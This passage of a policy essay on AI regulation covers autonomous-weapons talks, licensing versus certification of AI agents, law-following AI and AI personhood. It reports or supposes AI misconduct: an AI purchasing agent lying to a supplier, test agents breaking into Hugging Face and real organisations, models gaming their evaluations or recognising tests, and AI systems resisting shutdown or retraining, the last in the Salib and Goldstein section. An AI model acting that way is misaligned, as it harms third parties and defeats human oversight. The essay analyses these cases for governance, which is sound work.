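The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Løvold describes how the majority gave way overnight. A "protocol", which would have been binding, became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone from the text.

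The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument. Jurist reports that the parties will not decide whether it is binding until it has been drafted. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate.

Russia mainly argues that existing law already covers these weapons. It told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that the weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States preferred voluntary norms. It had also argued in September that the experts should first work out in more detail how existing rules apply. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out that both countries are large arms producers. They therefore have an obvious interest in avoiding new binding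 rules.

The Russian argument is partly right, because distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to the drone whether or not anyone signs a new treaty. But these principles do not limit how long a weapon may search for targets without supervision or establish whether it may target people at all, and if every state chooses its own form of control, some will choose very little. The claim that accurate weapons spare civilians may also be true, but it supports allowing the weapons and gives little reason to leave control undefined.

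Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Russia, China and the United States never joined that ban. For this sort of reason, South Africa and South Korea warned in September against moving the talks.

### The Pentagon's directive

The most detailed public rules on autonomous weapons in the United States are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but many of them need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the department can waive the reviews in urgent cases.

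The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The 2012 version said "human operator". Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human still makes the judgement, although some readers saw the missing word as a loosening. The boundary with "semi-autonomous" weapons is less clear. These are *intended* to engage only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon is one that *can* select them itself. A drone with an automatic mode that its makers do not expect anyone to use arguably fits both definitions. The Geneva wording avoids this problem because it depends on capability. The distinction matters in practice because semi-autonomous weapons are generally exempt from the senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous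 Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

President Trump ordered a new version in June 2026, with a deadline of 90 days. The government had not published it by late September, according to 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026).

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the directive's review process into law and define what human judgement requires. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid the use of AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not in choosing nuclear targets.

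The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The office that would have to test the weapons against realistic enemies faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. If the cut left the office unable to carry out the tests, the testing rule would achieve little.

### Rules for the weapon or for the commander?

Rules on human control set requirements for both the weapon and the people who use it. Engineers have to build in a stop switch, a readable display and a log. The commander is responsible for choosing the place, time and target. The EU's AI Act, which does not apply to military systems, divides human oversight of some civilian systems in much the same way.

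Neither kind of rule works well without the other. A commander cannot call off an attack if the drone has no way to receive the order, and good equipment does not ensure that anyone exercises judgement. InternetUA reports that the American military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If a person approves each target, the weapon that strikes it is not autonomous under the Geneva description, but a person who has 86 seconds may do little more than trust the machine. A better rule would take into account how much time and information that person had, as well as whether they approved the strike.

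Developers face the least legal risk under the laws of war. A commander can keep a drone away from a city but must rely on the developer to retrain a model that mistakes buses for lorries. The developer does not plan attacks, so the attacker's duties do not apply to it, and product liability may not either. In 1988 the US Supreme Court shielded military contractors from many claims over design defects, in a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned because he could not open the escape hatch. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Nobody can write a precise specification for everything a learning system will do, so a court might refuse this defence to the developer of an autonomous weapon. Until a court does so, the government's reviewers and buyers are the main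 check on the developer.

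## Prior approval: certifying a product or licensing a driver or clinician

A weapons review takes place before anyone fires the weapon. Civilian law also requires advance permission for many dangerous things, either by certifying a design or by licensing an actor for a role. Under certification, once a manufacturer shows that a type of aircraft meets safety standards, airlines may fly any aircraft of that type. Under licensing, a driver who passes a test may drive cars but perhaps not lorries, and can lose the licence for driving drunk even if the car is safe.

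Regulators certify a product by testing a few units, on the assumption that the rest behave alike. Licensing assumes that no test can fully assess a person, so regulators allow a driver or clinician a limited role, monitor what happens and keep the power to withdraw permission. Neither approach fits AI agents neatly, because copies of an agent are identical but their behaviour depends on the task.

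### Software as the driver

In the United States, the federal government regulates cars and the states license drivers. Google complicated this division by designing a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Many federal standards refer to a driver, for example by requiring controls within the driver's reach, so Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) who the driver of its car was. In a February 2016 letter, the agency accepted that the driver was the self-driving system, since nobody in the car could drive it.

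The letter only interpreted equipment standards for one design. It gave the software no licence, duties or liability, though many people thought it did more. Google still needed an exemption or a new rule, because one standard required a foot-operated brake, which software could not use. NHTSA has since worked mainly on the rules for the car. In 2022 it adapted its crash-protection standards to vehicles without driving controls. In August 2025 it granted an exemption for demonstration rides in Amazon's Zoox robotaxis, which have no steering wheel. A month later it announced plans to revise more standards.

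Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves the driver's responsibilities to a company. A vehicle can legally drive itself only if the government has authorised it and a company of good repute and sound finances has agreed to take responsibility for how it drives. The Act's safety principles must be designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives, but is still responsible for things like insurance and for taking over when the car gives a proper signal to do so. A 2018 statute makes the insurer compensate victims first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

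If the car breaks traffic rules, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the authorisation. This combines certification and licensing, since officials judge the vehicle's design beforehand and the company's conduct afterwards. A human who kills someone by driving dangerously can go to prison, whereas a company whose software makes the same mistake would normally face regulatory penalties. But the regulator can correct every car at once, which no court can do with human drivers. The Act is not yet fully in effect. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to allow small driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and to complete the system in the second half of 2027.

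In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket, because their forms had no box for a robot driver. Since July 2026, a state law has let officers send the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the company must pass to the Department of Motor Vehicles, generally within 72 hours. The department can use the notice, which is not a fine, as a record of conduct when it decides whether to restrict or suspend the company's permit.

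The department has used this power. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise also recalled 950 cars to change their software. A recall is a remedy for a defective product, whereas the department suspended the permits because the accident gave it reason to distrust the operator. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

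### How much testing is enough?

A calculation shows why regulators rely on conduct after approval. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, a regulator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to cars. American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. If a software update changes how the cars drive, some of that evidence may no longer count.

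California issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and carrying the public. A company therefore earns a larger role as evidence accumulates, without having to provide all the proof at the start. Learner drivers and junior doctors progress in much the same way.

### AI as a medical device

The United States divides responsibility in medicine as it does for cars and drivers. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises devices, and the states license clinicians. By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, many of which analyse scans and leave the decision to a doctor.

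A few medical devices make clinical decisions themselves. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic damage and determines whether a clinic should refer the patient, with no specialist reviewing the image. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. Its maker carries malpractice insurance, as a doctor would. Certification suits IDx-DR well despite its autonomy, because it does one fixed task and the trial measured its performance on that task.

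Changes to the software are harder to certify. The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a plan describing future modifications and how it will test them, and then make those changes without a new application. This works if the manufacturer knows roughly what it will change. Such a plan would be difficult to write for a general-purpose model that can discuss any illness.

### AI as a clinician

Utah is trying something closer to a licence. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax rules for a company while it tests a product, and in January 2026 it announced a pilot with Doctronic. The company's AI system asks patients about their health and renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, for $4, without a doctor approving each renewal. It may handle about 190 common drugs, but no opioids or other controlled substances, and it must refer uncertain cases to a human. Doctors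 check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before they go out, then review a sample of later ones.

These conditions resemble a junior doctor's. The role is narrow, supervision falls as experience grows, and the state can end the arrangement. But even if doctors found no dangerous mistake in the initial check of 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% (3/250). At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include about 1,200 dangerous mistakes, so the later sampling matters more than the initial check.

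In Doctronic's best-known result, which predates the pilot, its system's treatment plans matched those of human clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That is encouraging, but agreement is an imperfect measure of safety because two clinicians can agree on a plan and both be wrong. Urgent care is also a different task from noticing that a patient who wants more blood-pressure tablets has developed a kidney problem. A better measure for the pilot would be whether its patients come to harm more often than similar patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs. Doctors often renew prescriptions with little thought, and some patients go without because they can't get an appointment, so the AI system could be an improvement without being perfect.

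Other proposals would extend this approach. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill from Representative David Schweikert, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it, so the system would in effect need both a certificate and a licence. Eric Bressman and colleagues discussed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025 whether to license clinical AI much as states license doctors. Licensing boards would have to change a good deal, because they know how to investigate an individual doctor for a problem such as drinking, but a faulty model can affect thousands of patients at once, and its faults may appear only in statistics that no single patient can see.

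### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, grew out of the product-safety law that covers toys and lifts. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider is roughly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. For most high-risk uses, the provider does this assessment itself.

A system's class depends mainly on its "intended purpose", the use the provider has in mind. Hiring, credit scoring and access to education are on the high-risk list, while negotiating with suppliers is not. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, build in logging and make it accurate and secure. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties begin on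 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. These requirements are sensible for software that recommends a decision and waits. An AI agent that screens 5,000 job applicants overnight is a harder case, because a recruiter has no reason to stop it until somebody notices a problem, and by then the rejections have gone out. Oversight of such an agent would have to include pauses before important steps. Article 14 leaves room for these pauses, since it requires oversight in proportion to the risk and the level of autonomy, but it does not say where they belong.

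The Act addresses one kind of change after sale. If a company uses a general office agent to screen job applicants, the company can itself become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties. This closes an obvious loophole, but it also puts the burden of testing on a company that cannot retrain the model and may not realise that an instruction to the agent has changed the company's legal position.

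Almost none of this would apply to the purchasing agent. The main exception is a transparency rule, in force since August 2026, requiring systems that deal directly with people to be designed to tell them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The supplier's sales manager would at least know that an AI was writing the emails.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, on which developers build most AI agents. The strictest apply to the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, although providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can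 demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers somewhat resemble a licensing authority's, since the Commission can act on what a model does after release.

Lawyers disagree about whether any of this covers a model that a company is still testing, as OpenAI was when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, which on a plain reading includes internal tests. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", and the attack had real-world effects. But the company has the stronger argument on this point, because the Act defines such testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data about a system's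 intended purpose, and nobody planned a trial on Hugging Face.

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models provide a stronger argument against the exemption. Under them, the duty to manage systemic risk applies throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run, so a provider could not wait until release to think about containment. But guidelines do not bind courts, and this reading is hard to reconcile with a broad exemption for development. A court would probably also ask whether the model under test was a version of one already on sale. If it was, the provider would find it harder to describe the whole episode as pre-release research.

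### Approval in Washington

The United States has no comparable statute, but its government already influences which models companies may release. According to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for a 30-day review. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners. It got clearance for a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress describes this as formalising government approval.

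An informal licence has the disadvantages of a formal one but lacks published criteria, so a company cannot prepare for the review and the public cannot tell whether a model passed on its merits. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026), Democratic senators argued that a rigorous and predictable review needs a basis in statute.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

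| | Condition for release | Who tests | What the government could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verifiers | Dangerous models |
| MONITOR | Government approval | Independent verifiers | Any model without approval |
| SAFE AI | Government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Models it finds unacceptably dangerous |

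The July 2026 version of FRONTIER sets out such a scheme in detail. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) says that developers of the largest models would write and publish their own safety frameworks, subject to minimum requirements and an annual audit. Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's benefits to outweigh it. This is close to the risk-utility test in product liability, but applied before any harm occurs. The developer chooses and presumably pays the verifier, as companies do with financial auditors, who have sometimes been lenient with clients. The bill requires yearly reports on the verifiers' independence, evidently to address this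 risk.

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. If the developer challenged the order, the Secretary would have to justify it. This resembles an emergency suspension of a doctor's licence, but the threshold is much higher. A catastrophic risk means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The loss to the purchasing agent's supplier would not qualify, because it is about $200,000 and is not damage to property.

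The bill's list of qualifying incidents includes conduct without meaningful human oversight that "would constitute" murder, assault, extortion or theft. Although the bill is about testing products, officials would have to judge software's behaviour as if it were a person's.

MONITOR is the closest of the three to a licence, since Hashim and colleagues call it a "full-on licensing regime". But it gives permission to release a model, whereas a doctor's licence gives permission to treat patients. A regulator that approves a release still has to guess what customers will ask the model to do. Tying approval to release would also leave out the testing period, which is when the agents that attacked Hugging Face emerged.

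Under SAFE AI, evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require specified levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The limit on capability gains goes beyond certifying single products, because a company could exceed it with a series of models that each passed its test. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The supplier could use this to recover its $200,000 only if the final text covers purely financial loss.

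The sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This power would start almost at once, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. Putting evaluators inside companies requires people who are skilled enough to find problems and willing to work for a government salary. Independent verifiers could pay more, which is a fair argument for the other two bills, provided that developers do not choose the verifiers that scrutinize them least.

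### Tasks chosen after the sale

All three bills rely on tests, but the science of testing is immature. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports licensed verifiers but concedes that adequate tests do not exist yet and that nobody can say when a model has been tested enough. Some of this will improve with money and practice, but the variety of tasks is a harder problem.

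Suppose an examiner certifies the purchasing agent's model after testing it on a broad set of office tasks and finding serious misconduct in one run in 1,000. Negotiations make up 1% of the set. The model could misbehave in 5% of negotiations and 0.05% of everything else and still produce that average (0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.05% ≈ 0.1%). The retailer uses the model only to negotiate, so its suppliers would then face a risk of one in 20, fifty times the rate the examiner found.

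The examiner could publish a separate rate for each kind of task, but the retailer also chooses the instructions, tools and permissions. Twenty tools that can each be on or off allow more than a million combinations, even if the instructions stay the same. The same certified model may also behave quite differently when told to "cut costs" than when told to "cut costs, but never state a price you cannot source".

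A test is also less informative if its subject can recognise it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. An AI agent might do something similar without anyone programming it to. METR's finding that OpenAI's agents focused mainly on how their evaluation was scored adds to this concern.

Licensing by role would solve part of this problem. A regulator could permit the purchasing agent to order stock worth up to $50,000, provided it had no access to outside systems and a person checked its first few hundred negotiations. A retailer that also wanted it to hire staff would need a separate permission. This would cost too much for a small shop, so such licences make sense only where mistakes are serious, as in medicine, or where one licence can cover many users.

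A company has to hold an AI agent's licence, as in Britain and California, because the threat of losing it does not deter the agent. A human driver keeps the same record for life, but a software update can change how a whole fleet drives overnight, and the regulator must then decide whether the old record still counts. Suspending one doctor inconveniences that doctor's patients, whereas suspending a model used in a thousand clinics might do more harm than the fault that prompted it, which would make a regulator reluctant to act.

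Licensing also depends on somebody noticing misconduct. The police in San Bruno saw the illegal U-turn and knew whose car it was. But the purchasing agent lied in a private email, and the supplier's staff, the only people in a position to complain, believed the lie.

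## Giving AI systems legal duties or legal personhood

Licensing requirements, recalls and damages apply to human beings, companies or states. Some lawyers would put duties on the AI agent as well, so that the law would forbid an AI purchasing agent itself from lying to a supplier. Others would make AI systems legal persons that can own property, sign contracts and be sued. People often confuse the two proposals because both treat AI systems as actors. But an AI agent can have duties without any rights, and most objections to AI personhood are about the rights.

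### Duties without personhood

O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build AI agents that obey the law even when their users would prefer otherwise. They call such a system a law-following AI, an idea Cullen O'Keefe had set out in a 2022 forum post, *Law-Following AI 1*. It would be a "legal actor", meaning that the law would treat its acts as its own and courts could judge them against its duties. A legal actor would have many duties but almost no rights. The law already separates the two, since a baby has many rights and almost no duties.

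There is a good reply to the objection that tools cannot have duties. Nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

The proposal targets "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and obey the law only when breaking it isn't worth the risk, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. An AI henchman might be a more effective criminal than a person because it has no reason to testify in exchange for a lighter sentence, its owner can erase its memory, and it may hide its crimes even from its principal, who can then truthfully deny knowing about them.

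O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about governments. In one of their scenarios, a president in 2032 secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival. The agents hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human soldier would have a duty to disobey that order. Lawsuits and prosecutions are a weak deterrent because officials often have immunity and presidents can issue pardons. It therefore matters a good deal whether the agents themselves would refuse.

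### How a law-following AI would work

Someone first has to choose which laws AI systems must follow. O'Keefe and colleagues would start with the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law. They are unsure how much further to go, and do not insist that AI systems obey laws against jaywalking. A commenter on the 2022 post objected that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. But that depends on whose preferences it follows, since the president in the scenario wanted the murder.

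The AI agent then has to apply those laws to each step it plans. If the purchasing agent were told to cut costs, it might consider inventing a rival's quote. It would look for the relevant law, conclude that the lie was illegal, and either bargain honestly or tell the retailer that it could not get a lower price. Refusing to lie would not be disloyal, because under agency law even a human agent has no duty to follow unlawful instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that, for this purpose, it could be enough that the agent never makes false statements to obtain someone else's property, so no one would have to decide whether it can intend to deceive.

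When it is unclear whether an act is legal, the AI agent could predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to leave out ways of winning that are unrelated to the act's legality, such as bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon. The agent could consult human lawyers about the hardest questions. O'Keefe and colleagues would also let it take some legal risks, as companies do when their lawyers say a plan is probably lawful.

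A government department could deploy an AI agent in a sensitive role only if the agent had reached a minimum score in tests of whether it follows the law. O'Keefe and colleagues are less certain about requiring this of private companies, because they fear that a general approval system would restrict innovation and personal liberty. A lighter rule would make developers publish which laws they tell their agents to follow and how reliably the agents follow them. After the event, courts could also hold whoever deployed a henchman liable for the harm it did, including purely financial harm, and let people cancel contracts that it had tricked them into. Either remedy would help the purchasing agent's supplier.

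OpenAI's published rules already require its models to comply with applicable laws. But Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that obeying the law is not among the "hard constraints" in the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Kolt adds that simply instructing an AI agent to comply with the relevant law sometimes makes it more law-abiding.

### Whose law, and who interprets it?

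Legal knowledge is no longer the main obstacle to AI systems following the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. Establishing the facts can be harder than knowing the law. The Claude models that broke into real organisations during Anthropic's tests had been told they were in a simulation, and a law-following AI that believed this would have seen nothing illegal in going ahead.

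Many laws are vague, or are tolerable only because officials rarely enforce them. Scholars at the workshop, held in Cambridge in August 2025, compared law-following AI to perfect enforcement, which people resent even for traffic laws they support. Automatic compliance could give forgotten rules effects that their drafters never intended. Developers would also have to decide whether their systems should follow a statute's literal wording or its purpose, which judges still disagree about.

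Law can be unjust as well. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to ethics as a guide for AI partly because elected legislatures make it, which is a much weaker argument in a dictatorship. Even democracies pass unjust laws. In 1850 the United States made it a crime to help people escape from slavery, and software built to obey every federal criminal law would have refused to help them. Limiting the system to the most basic laws avoids most such cases, but someone has to choose those laws, which requires the kind of moral judgement the proposal was supposed to make less necessary.

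Legal systems also conflict. An American court may order a company to hand over customer records that European data protection law forbids it to send. The company can negotiate, appeal or decide which penalty to face. An AI agent that must never break the law has no permitted option, and one allowed to choose which law to break needs a rule about which country's law comes first. The basic prohibitions on murder, theft and fraud cause less trouble because most countries share them.

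The most difficult objection is about who decides what the law means. If every law-following AI adopted the latest court ruling, one trial judge could change the behaviour of millions of systems at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. The executive branch is a bigger problem. An American president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the government's own staff, so the president in the scenario might obtain a legal opinion that the killing was lawful. If AI agents must accept that opinion, they offer no protection against the abuse that O'Keefe and colleagues fear most, but if they may reject it, software can overrule an elected president on a point of law. Allowing them to reject it seems the lesser evil when the order is to murder a political opponent, but O'Keefe and colleagues leave the general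 question open.

### Is a duty without a sanction a duty?

The nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin thought that a legal duty was a command backed by the threat of punishment. A court could punish an AI agent that broke the law by ordering someone to switch it off, alter it or delete it. Kolt doubts that such threats would deter software at all. Kolt adds that developers may not want to build in a punishment that costs them business, and that it may be impossible to switch off a system much more capable than people.

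H. L. A. Hart, a twentieth-century critic of Austin, argued that people in a working legal system use rules to judge their own conduct, not merely to predict when they will be punished. Kolt thinks an AI agent that treated law this way would be very desirable, because it might respect a law's purpose even when nobody was watching. Such an agent would be hard to distinguish from one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, is similarly more confident about the proposal's legal side than its engineering.

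Hernandez Delgado compares AI agents to Spanish entities that have obligations but no legal personality. Spanish tax law, for instance, treats an estate that no heir has yet accepted as a taxpayer. An estate can't be deterred, but the duty works because the people who control its assets have to pay. An AI agent's duty could work the same way, with the sanction falling on its developer or deployer.

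A legislature could order companies to build systems that do not commit fraud, but one reason to give the AI agent a duty of its own is that this would fill a gap in employment law. Vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer. If the purchasing agent has a duty not to deceive suppliers, it can breach that duty, and a court can then hold the retailer liable without finding anyone careless or punishing the agent. A statute could get the same result by making companies liable for what their software does as if an employee had done it, so duties for AI agents are convenient but not necessary.

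Some scholars at the workshop feared that talk of an AI agent's duties would distract from its developer. Others thought duties were unworkable without some rights, such as a right to a lawyer or an appeal. The second worry is less serious if the company pays, because it has lawyers and can appeal. However, O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the people who have had legal duties but no rights were slaves. They reject slavery as a model for anything, and accept that societies may find it hard to keep refusing rights to AI agents that become important enough.

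### When the law is no match for the system

Kolt is mainly concerned with AI agents that outperform people at most intellectual work. Such a system might obey every law and still do great damage. Kolt quotes Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI all the world's financial data and laws and asking it for "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects it to find loopholes, including some that people would never notice. The individually harmless decisions of a billion AI agents might also add up to a disaster. Corporations and governments already cause problems like these, and Kolt describes the law's record in dealing with them as mixed.

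AI agents may also help write the law. Officials in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States have used AI, or planned to use it, to draft legislation or regulations, and Anthropic credits several Claude models as contributors to Claude's own constitution. A model that drafts rules about AI could make them lenient. If legislatures and courts all relied on a handful of models, the same bias would appear in both statutes and judgments, and each institution would be a weaker check on the other. Drafting rules gives a model far less power than approving them, but the risk grows if the drafts become too long or complicated for legislators to read, as some human drafts already are.

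### Slaves, ships and companies

Supporters of AI personhood often begin with historical precedents such as the Roman *peculium*, a slave's fund that could limit the master's liability. But the slave never became a legal person and the fund belonged to the master, so the *peculium* is a precedent for limiting an owner's liability. Roman law also protected creditors from abuse of this limit. A master who emptied the fund to cheat them still had to count what he had taken out as part of it, and he owed them any profit he had kept from the deal. Modern proposals tend to leave out such safeguards.

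Ships came closer to having legal responsibility of their own. In admiralty law, a creditor can sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it. In 1844 the US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of an armed brig, the *Malek Adhel*, whose captain had attacked other vessels, although its owners had done nothing wrong. The rule was practical because the owners might be thousands of miles away while the ship was in the harbour. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that such cases are really about people's claims to the thing. Seizure also depends on the thing being valuable, and if the supplier seized a copy of the purchasing agent, it could not sell the copy for much.

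Companies are full legal persons that can own property, make contracts and commit crimes, and their shareholders usually lose no more than they invested. But a company can form only for lawful purposes, its directors breach their own duties if they deliberately make it break the law, and a court can dissolve it for persistent crime. Most of these controls work because people run companies and can be sued, disqualified or imprisoned. An AI system with legal personhood would have the same legal powers as a company, but there might be no person running it who could be held responsible.

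### The European Parliament's electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123 to ask the European Commission for rules on robots. Its resolution listed several ideas for the Commission to study, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last idea was to create, in the long run, a new status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

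This was a suggestion for study, but it got most of the attention. More than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics signed an open letter in 2018 calling the idea inappropriate. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that no existing model of personhood fitted, because a robot should not have human rights and a company has people who direct it. The Commission did not take up the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

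The letter's point about capability is weaker today than its legal argument. AI agents now make decisions that nobody foresaw, which was the problem the Parliament had in mind, but this does not show that the agents themselves should pay damages.

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI systems. *Operational Agency* cites statutes in Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024). Both also exclude natural features, since New Zealand and other countries have recognised rivers as persons. Utah's statute excludes plants, weather and astronomical objects as well. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by forbidding AI systems to own property or serve as company directors.

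The Ohio bill addresses a possible loophole in laws that only deny AI personhood. Law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law may already let someone set up a limited liability company, write its rules so that it must follow a program's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. The company would be the legal person, and the program would run it. Bans on personhood do not rule out giving AI systems duties, because a legal actor could have duties without being a person.

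### Peace through trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for AI rights on the unusual ground that they would protect humans. They assume that companies will build highly capable AI systems with goals that people do not share. Humans will want to switch such systems off or retrain them, and the systems will have reason to resist.

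The argument uses a game theory model in which humans and an AI system can each attack the other or leave it alone. In these illustrative figures, the first number in each cell is the benefit to humans and the second is the benefit to the AI system.

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Humans and the AI system face a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI system is peaceful, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by leaving it alone. If it attacks, humans get 1 by attacking too and 0 by doing nothing. Attacking is better for humans either way, and the same is true for the AI system, so both attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had been peaceful.

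Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection animals have, would change little. They would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs. An AI system could then sell its work and keep the proceeds, and humans and AI systems would both gain from trading for as long as they remained at peace.

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
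|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AI alone | 7, 7 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

With trade, each side does better by staying peaceful if it expects the other to do the same, because 7 is more than 5. Trade does not guarantee peace, since a side that expects an attack should still fight. With these figures, peace is the better choice for a side that thinks the other is more than one-third likely to be peaceful (7*p* is greater than 5*p* + 1 − *p* when *p* is above 1/3).

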